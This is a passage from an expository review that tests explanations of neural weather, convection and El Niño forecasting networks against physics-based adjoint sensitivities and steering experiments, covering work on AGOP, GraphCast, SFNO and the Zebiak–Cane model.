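| FNO | 4 | About 0.3 | Close to 2 |

The second-best forecaster agreed with the adjoint no better than the worst one did. A blank map would have had a lower relative error than the average map from any network except IFactFormer-RB. Together, the cosine and relative error indicate that the maps from the Swin Transformer and FNO were roughly twice as strong as they should have been. IFactFormer-RB's relative error of 0.6 is about as low as a cosine of 0.8 allows, so most of its error was in the pattern, not the strength.

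In the adjoint map for one example, the initial temperature that mattered lay in a long band beside the target region, along the edge of a plume that later moved into it. The band shrank toward the region as the target time approached. IFactFormer-RB reproduced this pattern well. The Swin Transformer's map broke the band into patches of mixed sign, with exaggerated values near the target and little sensitivity along much of the plume's path. The model's forecast was good, but a researcher using its map to find the origin of the warmth would have looked in the wrong places.

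The networks ranked similarly for other target regions and longer lead times. Chen and colleagues also checked forecast quality using the Nusselt number, which measures how much heat the moving fluid carries between the plates, but this did not reveal the problem either. The Swin Transformer eventually fell behind AFNO, though FNO had much larger errors at first, and the results gave no sign of sensitivities as poor as those found in the adjoint comparison.

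### A check with finite perturbations

Gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes, so the differences between the maps might not matter for changes of realistic size. To test this, Chen and colleagues altered the starting states by various amounts and ran both the simulation and the networks from them.

The adjoint closely predicted the simulation's actual response to all but the largest alterations, so the linear approximation was good enough for most of the test. Each network's gradients also closely predicted how that network's own forecast would change, so the sensitivity maps were faithful to the networks. But the networks' responses differed from the simulation's by far more than the linear approximation could explain. IFactFormer-RB came closest to the simulation, followed by AFNO, FNO and the Swin Transformer.

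The error therefore came from what the networks had learned, not from the explanation method. Such errors also affect estimates of uncertainty. Forecasters make these estimates by running a model from many slightly different starting states, so a network that responds wrongly to those differences will give a misleading spread of forecasts even if its central forecast is accurate.

Nobody yet knows why the architectures differ. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the Fourier networks may lose small-scale pathways because they limit or thin out the waves they use, that the Swin Transformer's windows may break up long-range connections, and that working along one axis at a time may preserve them. The differences could also come from the number of parameters, how well the training worked or the smoothness of the units, and separating these causes would require changing one at a time.

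The experiment has other limits. The flow is two-dimensional and has no seasons, land or missing variables, and the training data contain no measurement errors. The study tests only gradients, so it gives no direct evidence about Integrated Gradients, Shapley values or LRP in a fluid. It also examines an El Niño network, but no matched adjoint exists for that case.

### Forecast skill as evidence of learned physics

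Both studies show that a network can forecast well without its explanations being physically accurate throughout. In the Lorenz-63 study, the accuracy of a single network's explanations varied between states of the system, while in the convection study, accuracy varied between networks trained on the same system. Skill was still some evidence of physical accuracy, since the best convection forecaster also had the best sensitivities and the Lorenz network's explanations matched the physics closely overall. But a researcher could not have used forecast skill alone to decide which of the skilful networks to trust, or in which states to trust a network's explanations.

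*When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* makes a larger comparison, covering 74 trained networks on four chaotic equations. For each network, it divides the actual error of a long forecast by the error that would result if the network made the same mistake at every step but the true equations carried the mistakes forward. A ratio of 1 means that the network amplifies its own errors as much as the true equations would. For one equation, a network of one design had a ratio of about 1. A network of another design had a ratio of about 6, because its actual error was 0.84 and the true equations would have produced an error of only 0.13.

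Of the 74 networks, 34 had ratios of 1.25 or less and 20 had ratios of at least 4. Training on forecasts alone therefore produced the right error growth in nearly half of them. However, a good ratio is weaker evidence than a good sensitivity map, because it tests only the network's response to its own errors, and a network with a good ratio could still respond wrongly to other changes.

If forecast error constrains the derivatives too little, one remedy is to train on the derivatives as well. Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for several fluid problems in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, using a random sample of the true derivatives at each training step to limit computation. In a turbulent flow, this reduced an FNO's error at the end of a long rollout from 0.276 to 0.086. The networks improved even more at inferring a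 flow's initial state from observations, a task that relies directly on gradients. The advantage in ordinary forecasts shrank with more training data.

Further training on derivatives can also increase forecast error. In the comparison of 74 networks, it reduced the error of all 20 networks with ratios of at least 4. But among the smaller networks whose ratios were already close to 1, it made the error about 1.7 times larger, because they became less accurate at each single step and had no excess amplification to reduce. This training also requires true derivatives, which researchers can get from a simulation or an adjoint model but not from observations alone.

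## El Niño forecasts in a simplified climate model

In October 2026, Hui and colleagues trained networks on the output of a simplified climate model and computed explanations of the networks' forecasts. They then changed the climate model's state in the directions given by those explanations to see whether El Niños and La Niñas followed.

### The Zebiak–Cane model

Stephen Zebiak and Mark Cane published their model of the tropical Pacific in 1987. Its ocean is a warm, moving layer above a motionless deep one, and the boundary between the layers is the thermocline. Its atmosphere is a single layer whose winds adjust immediately to the sea surface temperature. The winds, thermocline and surface temperature affect one another, so the model contains the Bjerknes feedback. It calculates only anomalies from a fixed seasonal cycle.

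Heat builds up along the model's equator before warm events and drains away during them, so a good explanation of a long-range forecast should include the depth of the equatorial thermocline. Vialard, Jin and colleagues write in *The El Niño Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Recharge Oscillator Conceptual Model* that models of this kind played an essential role in working out the basic dynamics of the El Niño cycle, which theorists later condensed into simpler models such as the recharge oscillator.

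The model is much simpler than the real Pacific. Guardamagna, Wieners and Dijkstra (2025), in *Explaining the high skill of reservoir computing methods in El Niño prediction*, point out that the model's ocean and atmosphere waves are all linear. In their version, which adds random winds, a small neural network predicted El Niño only modestly better than a linear regression.

Hui and colleagues simulated 12,000 years and saved three states per month. They used the first 10,000 years, or 360,000 states, for training, the next 1,000 years to decide when to stop training, and the last 1,000 for testing. Each input has four maps of 20 by 27 points, showing sea surface temperature, thermocline depth, and the east-west and north-south currents. Two more numbers give the time of year, bringing the input to 2,162 values. The output is the Niño-3 index, the average temperature anomaly in the box from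 5°S to 5°N and 150°W to 90°W. This box overlaps the eastern part of the Niño 3.4 region and extends farther toward South America.

Three kinds of network made the forecasts, each with a little over 200,000 adjustable parameters. One was fully connected, one was convolutional, and one was a vision transformer, which cuts the maps into 90 patches of 2 by 3 points and learns how the patches relate to one another. When trained on all 10,000 years of data, each network explained more than 95% of the variance in the index 10 months ahead. The choice of network mattered much less than the amount of training data and the lead time.

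### The average gradient outer product

Hui and colleagues wanted an explanation in the form of a physical pattern that someone could add to the ocean. They used f = x₁ − x₂ to show that an Integrated Gradients map can list contributions correctly without being such a pattern. The gradient is such a pattern, but it holds only near one state.

Their method collects gradients from many states z₁ to zₙ, in this case the whole training set:

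M = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(zⱼ) ∇f(zⱼ)ᵀ

Multiplying each entry of a gradient by every entry of the same gradient gives a 2,162 by 2,162 table. The average of these tables across gradients is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its diagonal entries are the forecast's mean squared sensitivity to each input. The other entries show whether the forecast tends to respond to two inputs in the same direction or in opposite directions.

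Averaging products avoids the cancellation that affects averages of signed maps. If a patch raises the forecast by 0.3 per degree in half of the states and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the average square is 0.09, and its square root recovers the strength of 0.3. The explanation of a state x therefore uses the square root of the matrix:

e = M^(1/2) (x − μ), scaled to length 1

Here μ is the mean state. If M is diagonal, each input's value is its anomaly times its typical sensitivity. Integrated Gradients instead uses the average signed sensitivity along one path. If all the gradients lie along a single line, as in a linear forecast, AGOP returns a vector exactly along that line, and the anomaly determines its sign.

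AGOP describes what the network responds to in general, weighted by what is unusual about the present ocean. The formula does not include the network's gradient at the state being explained. If the network used different signals in spring and autumn, AGOP would combine them in one matrix.

The matrix had been used earlier in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that networks learn by strengthening the features the matrix picks out. In one test, the matrix highlighted the eyes for a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered the network's accuracy by under 4 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27. The network was therefore relying mainly on the eyes rather than the lipstick, as the matrix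 had indicated.

Tests of related methods on data with known answers suggest when such averages work. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) used the diagonal of the matrix as one fixed map for all images. When the decisive shape stayed in one place and multiplied the background, the map's overlap with the right pixels was 0.34, against 0.05 for Integrated Gradients. When the shape moved around, the map scored 0.08 and Integrated Gradients 0.54. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested another variant, which ranked inputs best on three artificial tabular datasets but had no clear advantage on two real ones. The equatorial Pacific is always in the same place, which favours the method, although some El Niños peak in the central Pacific and others in the east.

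### Four scores

The researchers compared AGOP with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP on four scores:

- *Sensitivity* measures how strongly the forecast changes when the input moves along the explanation. The gradient scores 1 by definition.
- *Attribution* measures whether the part of the anomaly that lies along the explanation reproduces the forecast's difference from the baseline forecast.
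- *Robustness* measures how similar the explanation stays for nearby inputs, here the closest 1% of the training states.
- *Coherence* measures how smooth the explanation is across the map.

The table gives the scores for 10-month-lead forecasts of the most extreme El Niño in the test period, which reached +4.45°C. Each cell lists the convolutional network's score first and the transformer's second.

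| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.34 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.0015 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.48 / 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 / 0.41 | 0.035 / 0.67 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.39 / 0.13 |
| Gradient | 1 / 1 | 0.20 / 0.037 | 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.51 / 0.13 |

AGOP has the highest score in every column except sensitivity, and the gap is largest at long lead times. For forecasts one month ahead, all four methods scored at least 0.94 for robustness and 0.85 for coherence, averaged over five convolutional networks. At 12 months, the three older methods scored between 0.38 and 0.55 on both measures, while AGOP scored 0.80 for robustness and 0.72 for coherence.

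The same team designed the method and the scores, and the scores closely suit the method. Integrated Gradients scores only 0.035 for attribution on the convolutional network, even though its values add up to the forecast difference, because the score treats the map as a direction rather than a list of contributions. AGOP is robust partly because its matrix is the same for every input, so a small change in the ocean usually changes the explanation only a little, whereas a gradient can change abruptly.

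A map that copied the input anomaly and ignored the network would get a perfect attribution score, because the whole anomaly lies along it. It would also be robust and as smooth as the anomaly. Only the sensitivity score would show that the map ignored the network. AGOP's map lies between such a copy and a direction determined only by the network, and it would equal the copy if M treated all inputs alike. Its sensitivity score of about a third is well above zero, but Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP both scored higher on the transformer.

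An older scheme for climate science scores explanations on five properties, and the choice of properties there also affects which method wins.

### The network's design shows in the map

All three networks forecast the index well, but their AGOP maps looked different. The convolutional network's map was the smoothest. The fully connected network's map had small irregularities in the currents, and its coherence was 0.67. The transformer's thermocline map contained conspicuous blocks with no obvious physical meaning. The blocks follow the patches that the transformer divides its input into, each about 4 degrees of latitude by 17 degrees of longitude. Averaging over 360,000 gradients did not remove them, presumably because the patch borders are in the same place for every state.

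An oceanographer who saw only the transformer's map might have mistaken the edge of a block for a front or a current. Training networks of several designs on the same task is an easy way to catch this mistake, since a feature of the ocean should appear in all of their maps.

A smooth attribution map is easier to read and to compare with theory, but its smoothness is poor evidence that it is right. Blurring any map would raise its coherence score without making it more faithful, and if a network really does respond in blocks, a faithful map has to show them. AGOP's explanation of the transformer has the highest attribution score in the table but a coherence of only 0.34. A rough map is still a reason for suspicion, because ocean anomalies are broad and speckle often comes from the shattered gradients of deep networks.

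### What the explanations contain

Ten months before the extreme El Niño, AGOP's map for the convolutional network showed a deeper thermocline along the equator and a shallower one in the southeastern Pacific. The map for the strongest La Niña (−2.14°C) was almost its mirror image, with a cosine similarity of −0.96. Part of that symmetry comes from the method, because its map changes sign whenever the anomaly does.

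The equatorial part fits recharge theory and agrees with an older calculation that used no neural network. In *What caused the onset of the 1997–1998 El Niño?*, van Oldenborgh ran the adjoint of a detailed ocean model backward over six months. The ocean temperatures of 1 December 1996 accounted for 1.1°C of the Niño-3 index on 1 June 1997, mostly through deep warm water along the equator in the western Pacific.

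The southeastern lobe is less certain. It is a real precursor within the Zebiak–Cane model, where the southeastern thermocline had the expected sign before all 20 of the strongest warm events and all 23 of the strongest cold ones. Earlier research on the real ocean has documented exchanges of warm water that differ between the hemispheres, but not this lobe. Hui and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that may hold only in this model. The published cross-sections from the 1997 adjoint cannot confirm or rule out the lobe, because they average over 5°S to 5°N and it lies between about 11°S and 19°S.

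The two current fields make up 54.5% of the El Niño map at a 10-month lead, measured by squared values, while the thermocline makes up no more than about 30%. The currents in the map only slightly resemble those that usually precede strong events, with a cosine similarity of 0.33. Hui and colleagues interpret them as patterns the network is sensitive to, not as typical precursors. At shorter leads surface temperature dominates, and one month ahead it makes up about 90% of the map, as expected when the event is already visible.

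A network trained on the Zebiak–Cane model can forecast skilfully without sharing the model's sensitivities. Guardamagna and colleagues searched for the small starting errors that most change a forecast. For nine-month forecasts with the model, these errors were mainly in thermocline depth. For their network, which received only a few regional averages, the errors also had a strong surface temperature component.

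### Pushing the physical model

Hui and colleagues then tested whether AGOP's patterns for the convolutional network could steer the Zebiak–Cane model. They could not simply add a pattern to the ocean, because the model's internal state has 28,591 numbers, including wave amplitudes that the network never receives. They instead applied nine small changes, a₁ to a₉, over three months and chose them by solving

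minimize Σ aᵢᵀ C⁺ aᵢ, subject to eᵀx = q

Here eᵀx is the amount of the pattern e in the ocean state x at the end of the three months, and q is the target amount. C describes how the model's variables normally vary together, and C⁺ is its inverse in the directions where they vary at all. The penalty is therefore small for changes that resemble natural variations and large for unusual combinations. Unlike ordinary occlusion, this keeps the altered ocean fairly realistic. After the last change, the model ran for 10 months without further intervention.

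The first experiment started from the two extreme events and varied the amount of the pattern from 0 to 1.3 times its original value. Lowering it weakened both events and eventually reversed them. Raising it above the original value added little or nothing, which suggests that the response saturates.

The second experiment started from ten randomly chosen stretches of the simulation that did not lead to extremes. The researchers raised the pattern to the level it had before the extreme event and used the unchanged stretches as controls. Nine of the ten El Niño runs ended between 4.33°C and 4.59°C, close to the original 4.45°C, and the other reached 3.16°C. Nine La Niña runs ended between −1.46°C and −1.86°C, weaker than the original −2.14°C. The researchers left out the tenth because its calculation failed.

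They repeated the experiment with patterns from the other methods and with a composite, the average state before the strongest 10% of events. AGOP produced the most warming on average. For La Niña, AGOP, the gradient and the composite cooled the Pacific by similar amounts. All completed runs with these three patterns moved the index in the intended direction, while runs with the Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP patterns did so less consistently. The La Niña averages are not fully comparable, because only eight runs succeeded for the gradient and six for Integrated Gradients.

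The steering experiment is much stronger evidence than a map that resembles recharge theory. A map could resemble the theory because AGOP's formula includes the input anomaly, or because the reader knows what to look for. The steering experiment could have failed, since the optimization targeted only the amount of the pattern three months later, not the index 10 months after that, and the network played no part in the outcome. By contrast, Chen and colleagues, who also carried out the convection study, tested the gradients of CTEFNet, an existing El Niño forecasting network, by perturbing its inputs. The network's responses closely matched the gradients, which confirms that the gradients describe the network but cannot show that the ocean would respond the same way.

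The composite can be computed without a network, so its success limits what can be concluded about explanations from the experiment. AGOP improved on the composite for El Niño but not clearly for La Niña.

The experiment also cannot show which parts of the pattern cause the event. Suppose that equatorial heat drives El Niño, that a distant patch has no effect but correlates with the heat at 0.8, and that an explanation highlights only the patch. For a single change, raising the patch by one unit carries the smallest penalty, 1, when the heat also rises by 0.8, while raising the patch alone carries a penalty of 2.8. The optimizer would therefore raise both, and an El Niño would follow even though the patch did not cause it. The southeastern lobe could be such a patch. Changing the lobe while holding the equator fixed, and the reverse, would help to separate their effects.

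It is not known whether the patterns would steer a more realistic ocean. Guardamagna and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Qin and colleagues put a deep network's most effective perturbations into a full climate model and found that they grew similarly. The real Pacific would probably be harder to steer than the Zebiak–Cane model. In van Oldenborgh's calculation, the build-up of warm water explained only about 30% of the difference between the El Niño onset of 1997 and the cool conditions a year earlier. Bursts of westerly wind, which nobody could forecast months ahead, explained about 90%, and other influences partly offset the two.

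## Weather models compared with physics-based sensitivities

Researchers can check explanations of neural networks that forecast global weather against physics-based adjoints, which meteorologists had already built for the same atmosphere. Such checks are rarely possible in a realistic system. Errico's 1997 article *What Is an Adjoint Model?* describes sensitivity analysis as the main use of adjoints, from which all their other uses derive.

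This check is less strict than the one in the convection study, because the network and the adjoint come from different models. Close agreement is still good evidence for the network, but disagreement could be due to either the network or the adjoint.

### The moisture behind cyclone Xynthia

The storm Xynthia struck western Europe at the end of February 2010 and killed more than 50 people. In 2014, Doyle and colleagues studied it with the adjoint of COAMPS, a regional weather model. They computed how sensitive the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay was to the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the calculation with the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), a global network that advances 73 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps.

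A 36-hour forecast takes six steps, so the software applies the chain rule through all of them:

sensitivity to the starting state = ∂K/∂x₆ × J₆ × J₅ × J₄ × J₃ × J₂ × J₁

Here K is the kinetic energy, x₆ is the state after the sixth step, and each J is the Jacobian of one step. Multiplying from left to right carries one set of sensitivities backward, so the computer never has to store a whole Jacobian. The calculation took minutes on one ordinary processor.

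Both methods highlighted a filament of moist air about 40 km wide, stretching from west of the Azores toward Portugal inside an atmospheric river. Extra moisture in the filament strengthened the later winds, while extra moisture on either side weakened them, so the winds depended on the moisture contrast as well as the amount. The temperature sensitivities followed the same filament. Both wind maps also had an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal.

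Baño-Medina and colleagues compared the maps by eye, without a similarity score, and call the comparison "purely qualitative". The two models also started from different data, and the network uses relative humidity where COAMPS uses specific humidity. Maps that look similar can still contain large errors. In the convection study, Chen and colleagues found that AFNO, a forerunner of the SFNO design, roughly located the right region, but its average cosine similarity with the adjoint was only about 0.5.

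The researchers also changed the starting state in the direction of the sensitivities, by at most about 1 m/s in wind and 1°C in temperature, which is the typical size of errors in such data. The kinetic energy in parts of the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², from forecast values above 200 m²/s². Reversing the changes lowered it by about as much, so the response was nearly linear. The same changes made 20 degrees farther west had almost no effect on the energy in the bay. These tests show that the gradients describe the network well. Evidence that the response is physically realistic comes from Doyle and colleagues, who had seen a similar wind response when they altered the start of their physics-based forecast, although sea-level pressure changed more in their model than in the network.

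Some of the network's sensitivities looked wrong. The forecast depended on humidity high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this. It also depended much more on geopotential, which measures the height of pressure surfaces, than on any other variable, as did the forecasts for two typhoons. In the atmosphere, the temperature of a layer largely determines the distance between the pressure surfaces above and below it. The network receives temperature and geopotential as separate inputs, so it can rely more on one and less on the other without forecasting any worse. In COAMPS, geopotential follows from the other variables and cannot change on its own.

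Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that network gradients could work at lead times beyond five days, where adjoints usually fail, because the gradients do not assume that errors grow linearly. But a network's gradient, like an adjoint, is valid only for small changes.

### GraphCast and NeuralGCM over six hours

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) came to a much less favourable conclusion in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. They published a later version in *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2026. Data assimilation combines a short forecast with new observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. One common form, 4D-Var, uses an adjoint to calculate how to adjust the starting state, so an inaccurate adjoint would put errors into every forecast that follows.

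Two models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM, were tested against the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physics-based global model. GraphCast is a Google DeepMind neural network that passes information along a mesh covering the globe. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations of air flow with conventional numerical methods and uses neural networks for clouds, radiation and other processes too small for its grid.

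The researchers chose a single point in the core of the jet stream, about 10 km above the ground, and computed how sensitive its temperature on 1 January 2022 was to conditions six hours earlier. Air in a 60 m/s wind travels about 1,300 km in that time, so most of the influence should come from upstream.

The MPAS-A adjoint produced a wave-like pattern of temperature sensitivity upstream of the target point, whereas GraphCast's temperature sensitivity was zero everywhere except at that point. GraphCast's wind sensitivity extended upstream with a pattern and strength similar to MPAS-A's, but it also had a spike at the target point and noise at many heights. Its humidity sensitivity reached about the right distance upstream but was roughly ten times too strong.

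A forward test gave a matching result. When the researchers slightly changed the wind at the point, the disturbance spread downstream in both models, but in GraphCast a strong response also remained at that point six hours later.

GraphCast's unphysical sensitivities accurately reflect how the network responds and are unlikely to result from programming errors. The derivatives correctly predicted how the forecast responded to small changes, and the forward and backward calculations agreed to 15 digits.

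GraphCast's design may contribute to the spike, although the study did not test this. The network forecasts each new state by adding a learned change to the current one:

new temperature = current temperature + learned change

The first term alone gives every point a sensitivity of 1 to its own earlier value. The learned change cancels this sensitivity only if its derivative with respect to that value is −1, and training on forecast error may not make it exactly −1.

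NeuralGCM did better. Its sensitivities extended upstream in both temperature and wind, as expected from its conventional treatment of air flow. But they contained noise at several heights, especially in temperature, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the neural components.

The tenfold excess in humidity sensitivity is the least certain of these findings. The MPAS-A adjoint covers only air flow that the grid can resolve and omits convection and other small-scale processes. Moisture affects temperature largely by condensing, so the adjoint may underestimate the true sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity per g/kg could also exaggerate the difference, because much of GraphCast's excess was above the jet, where the air is very dry. For example, if a typical humidity change is 1 g/kg at one height and 0.01 g/kg at a higher one, and each shifts the forecast by 0.1°C, the sensitivities are 0.1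 and 10°C per g/kg. Even a small spurious response in dry air therefore produces a large value.

Unphysical responses cause problems in practice. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) tested GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather by repeatedly making short forecasts and correcting them with pressure observations. Small-scale noise grew with each cycle until the forecasts broke down. Smoothing the corrections did not fully solve the problem for GraphCast, whose correlations quickly became too weak.

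### Why the two comparisons differ

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Xynthia | Jet stream |
|---|---|---|
| Network | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM |
| Adjoint | COAMPS, including clouds and convection | MPAS-A, resolved air flow only |
| Weather | Rapidly strengthening storm | Strong, steady winds |
| Lead time | 36 hours (six SFNO steps) | 6 hours (one GraphCast step) |
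| Target | Wind energy averaged over a bay | Temperature at one point |

The choice of target could account for much of the difference in noise. The Bay of Biscay box covers about 500 points on SFNO's grid. If the noise in each point's sensitivities were independent, averaging over the box would make the noise about 22 times smaller than for a single-point target.

A longer lead time can also hide a local spike. For example, if half of a disturbance wrongly stays in place at each step, half remains there after one step but only 1/64 after six.

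The network's sensitivities may have matched the physics-based ones better for Xynthia than they would in other weather. In the Lorenz-63 experiment, the network's sensitivities were most accurate where small errors grow fastest, as they do in a storm that is strengthening quickly.

Differences between the networks probably matter too, since the four in the convection study had very different sensitivities after training on the same data. SFNO represents each field as a sum of smooth waves around the globe, which may suppress isolated spikes. GraphCast did poorly at one point in the jet stream but could still do well for a storm. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) describes features inside GraphCast that track the position of cyclones.

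The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their findings. Both found plausible upstream patterns in the wind and humidity sensitivities at high altitude that physics does not readily explain. A meteorologist looking for the source of a storm's moisture can ignore a faint false signal high above it, but a data assimilation system would use that signal to alter the starting state. Running SFNO and GraphCast on both cases, with the same target and adjoint, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the networks.

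### GraphDOP and raw observations

Most weather networks learn from reanalyses, which contain the physics of a conventional model. GraphDOP, developed at ECMWF, learns directly from satellite measurements and weather station reports. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) examined how the model's sensitivities formed during training.

One study computed the sensitivity of a neural network's 12-hour forecast of air temperature on Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, to one channel of a satellite instrument. That channel responds mainly to air temperature about 3 km above the surface. After 1,500 training iterations, the sensitivities were small. After 50,000, they formed a clear pattern, with the largest values west of the island, in the direction the prevailing wind comes from. The band of latitudes with any influence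 on the forecast had also widened, from 32–74°S to 18–90°S. The network's design limits how far information can travel in each layer but does not favour west over east, so the larger sensitivities to the west must have come from the data.

The researchers also looked at the remains of Hurricane Martin, which reached Ireland on 8 November 2022. In the 24-hour forecast of surface pressure over Ireland, the most influential water vapour measurements were slightly to the west, where the storm was at the time. In the 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts, they were farther west, around the low-pressure systems present on those days.

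This is weaker evidence than an adjoint comparison. A network that had learned only that weather at these latitudes moves east would also produce a westward shift. An adjoint could be used to check the sign and strength of the sensitivities as well as their location. Laloyaux and colleagues describe their comparison with the workings of a physics-based model as partly speculative.

They also applied a standard tool for estimating how much each observation improves a forecast. With e for the squared forecast error, its formula amounts to:

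change in error ≈ (xₐ − x_b) × ½ [∇e(x_b) + ∇e(xₐ)]

In a conventional system, x_b is the estimated state before the new observations arrive and xₐ is the state afterward. Suppose the forecast error is e = x² and the observations move x from 2 to 1. The gradients at these two points are 4 and 2, and multiplying their average, 3, by the change in x, −1, gives an estimated change in error of −3, which matches the actual fall from 4 to 1. Meteorologists developed this method independently of explainable AI, but it is in effect Integrated Gradients with x_b as the baseline and only two points on the path, applied to the forecast's error instead of the forecast. Applied to GraphDOP, the method indicated that the network combines information from satellites and conventional instruments.

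### Tracing forecast errors to the starting state

Gradients of the forecast error can also indicate where a bad forecast went wrong. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, checked such gradients with experiments on their own network, ConvCastNet. At every step of a forecast, they pulled one region toward the reanalysis, then measured whether the forecast improved elsewhere. Correcting the stratosphere or the lowest layer of the atmosphere substantially improved forecasts for the mid-latitudes. Correcting the tropics hardly helped, consistent with the error gradients, which showed almost no tropical influence.

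The agreement is evidence that the gradients are faithful, but both results describe the same network. Earlier research found that errors from the tropics spread to the mid-latitudes, so the missing tropical influence could be a shortcoming of ConvCastNet, which has a coarse 3-degree grid.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast's error gradients to change the starting state of its forecasts. Their method runs a forecast, compares it with what later happened, computes the gradient of the error with respect to the starting state, adjusts that state slightly, and repeats. Because it requires knowing the later weather, the method can be used to study errors but not to make forecasts. Over 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%, and forecasts kept some skill for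 about 30 days.

The gradients may have found real errors in the reanalysis, or the altered starting states may have compensated for errors in GraphCast. For example, if the true temperature starts and stays at 20°C but a model wrongly adds 0.5°C, starting it at 19.5°C produces a perfect forecast from a less accurate starting state. A second model without that bias would forecast 19.5°C from the same start, which is worse than its forecast from 20°C.

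Pangu-Weather's average improvement peaked at only 21%, on day four, when it was started from the states optimized for GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim (2026) investigated the discrepancy in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, using 36 starting dates from 2017. This time they also tried keeping the starting state fixed and adjusting GraphCast's weights separately for each forecast.

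Changing the weights worked almost as well, reducing GraphCast's training loss over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for changing the starting state and 80% for changing both. Even a correction with 1,536 parameters, about 0.004% as many as GraphCast has, reduced the error on day ten by 71%. A large reduction in error is therefore weak evidence of whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

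To separate the two, the researchers also tested changes to the starting state in Pangu-Weather, and accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it helped only GraphCast, they adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table shows the average reduction in error for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of forecast quality.

| What changed | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
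|---|---|---|
| Starting state, without referee | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with referee | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state and GraphCast's weights, with referee | 75% | Not applicable |

With the referee, the starting state accounted for much less of GraphCast's improvement, and the changed weights made up most of the difference. This suggests that much of the original 86% came from compensation for model error. It does not give an exact split, because the two kinds of change depend on each other. Without the new starting state, the changed weights improved the first day's forecast by 7% but made the fifth day's 9% worse.

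Some of the changes that passed this check may be real corrections. But the optimization selected them because they reduced Pangu-Weather's error on these same dates, so the 21% is not independent evidence. Vonich and Hakim add that changes reflecting errors shared by the two models, or biases in the reanalysis, could also pass. Independent observations and more models would test the changes more strongly.

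Giving GraphCast a different set of weight corrections for each forecast day reduced the error by 87%, but the extra freedom also makes the model more likely to overfit to one stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim had taken the 30-day result as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than scientists had thought, but they now doubt that interpretation.

### Attribution through a rollout

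Integrated Gradients can also explain a forecast made in several steps. The software runs every forecast step from each point on the path between the baseline and the actual starting state, then computes gradients back through those steps to the input. With 50 points on the path, explaining the fifth step takes 250 model steps forward and 250 backward. The attributions refer to the original input, not to the intermediate forecasts.

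*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) introduced software that applies attribution methods to Aurora, a Microsoft weather model. Its example is a forecast of humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level around Zurich, starting from noon UTC on 15 July 2024. For the first forecast step, Integrated Gradients assigned a positive contribution to temperatures southeast of the city and a negative one to an area near Lyon. RISE, a form of occlusion that hides random parts of the input, highlighted similar regions, which makes it less likely that the pattern came only from the path used by Integrated Gradients.

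At longer lead times these patches faded, and stronger contributions appeared over western France and northern Spain. The wind was blowing from there toward Zurich, so the network may have been responding to approaching air. No adjoint was available to confirm this, and Koprolin and colleagues caution that a visual match with the weather map does not establish a physical mechanism.

Errors in a network's derivatives can also build up over a rollout. If each six-hour step inflated the sensitivities by 10%, they would be 1.8 times their correct size after 36 hours (six steps) and 45 times after ten days (40 steps). Good agreement with an adjoint at 36 hours therefore does not validate a ten-day sensitivity map from the same network.

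Koprolin and colleagues ran two numerical checks on their software. In most cases, the Integrated Gradients attributions added up to within about 1% of the correct total, so the calculation used enough points on the path. When they replaced all of Aurora's trained weights with random ones, the learned structure in the maps disappeared, which confirms that the maps depend on what the network learned and not only on the input. They call the checks necessary but not a complete diagnosis. A network with GraphCast's false spike in the jet stream could pass both, because neither compares the network with the atmosphere.

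## Explanations of real El Niño forecasts

No network that forecasts the real El Niño has a matching adjoint, and nobody can experiment on the Pacific, so researchers have instead compared the explanations of several networks with theory, with each other, and with the ten or so El Niños in their test data.

### The 2019 heat maps

Ham and colleagues explained their convolutional network with a heat map computed from its last convolutional layer, which has 18 by 6 cells. To make a forecast, each neuron in the next layer adds up what all 108 cells send it and applies the tanh function, which flattens for large inputs. The heat map leaves out the addition and treats each cell as if it were alone:

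forecast = Σₙ wₙ × tanh( Σ aₙ(cell) + bₙ ) + c

heat map value of a cell = Σₙ wₙ × tanh( aₙ(cell) + bₙ/108 ) + c/108

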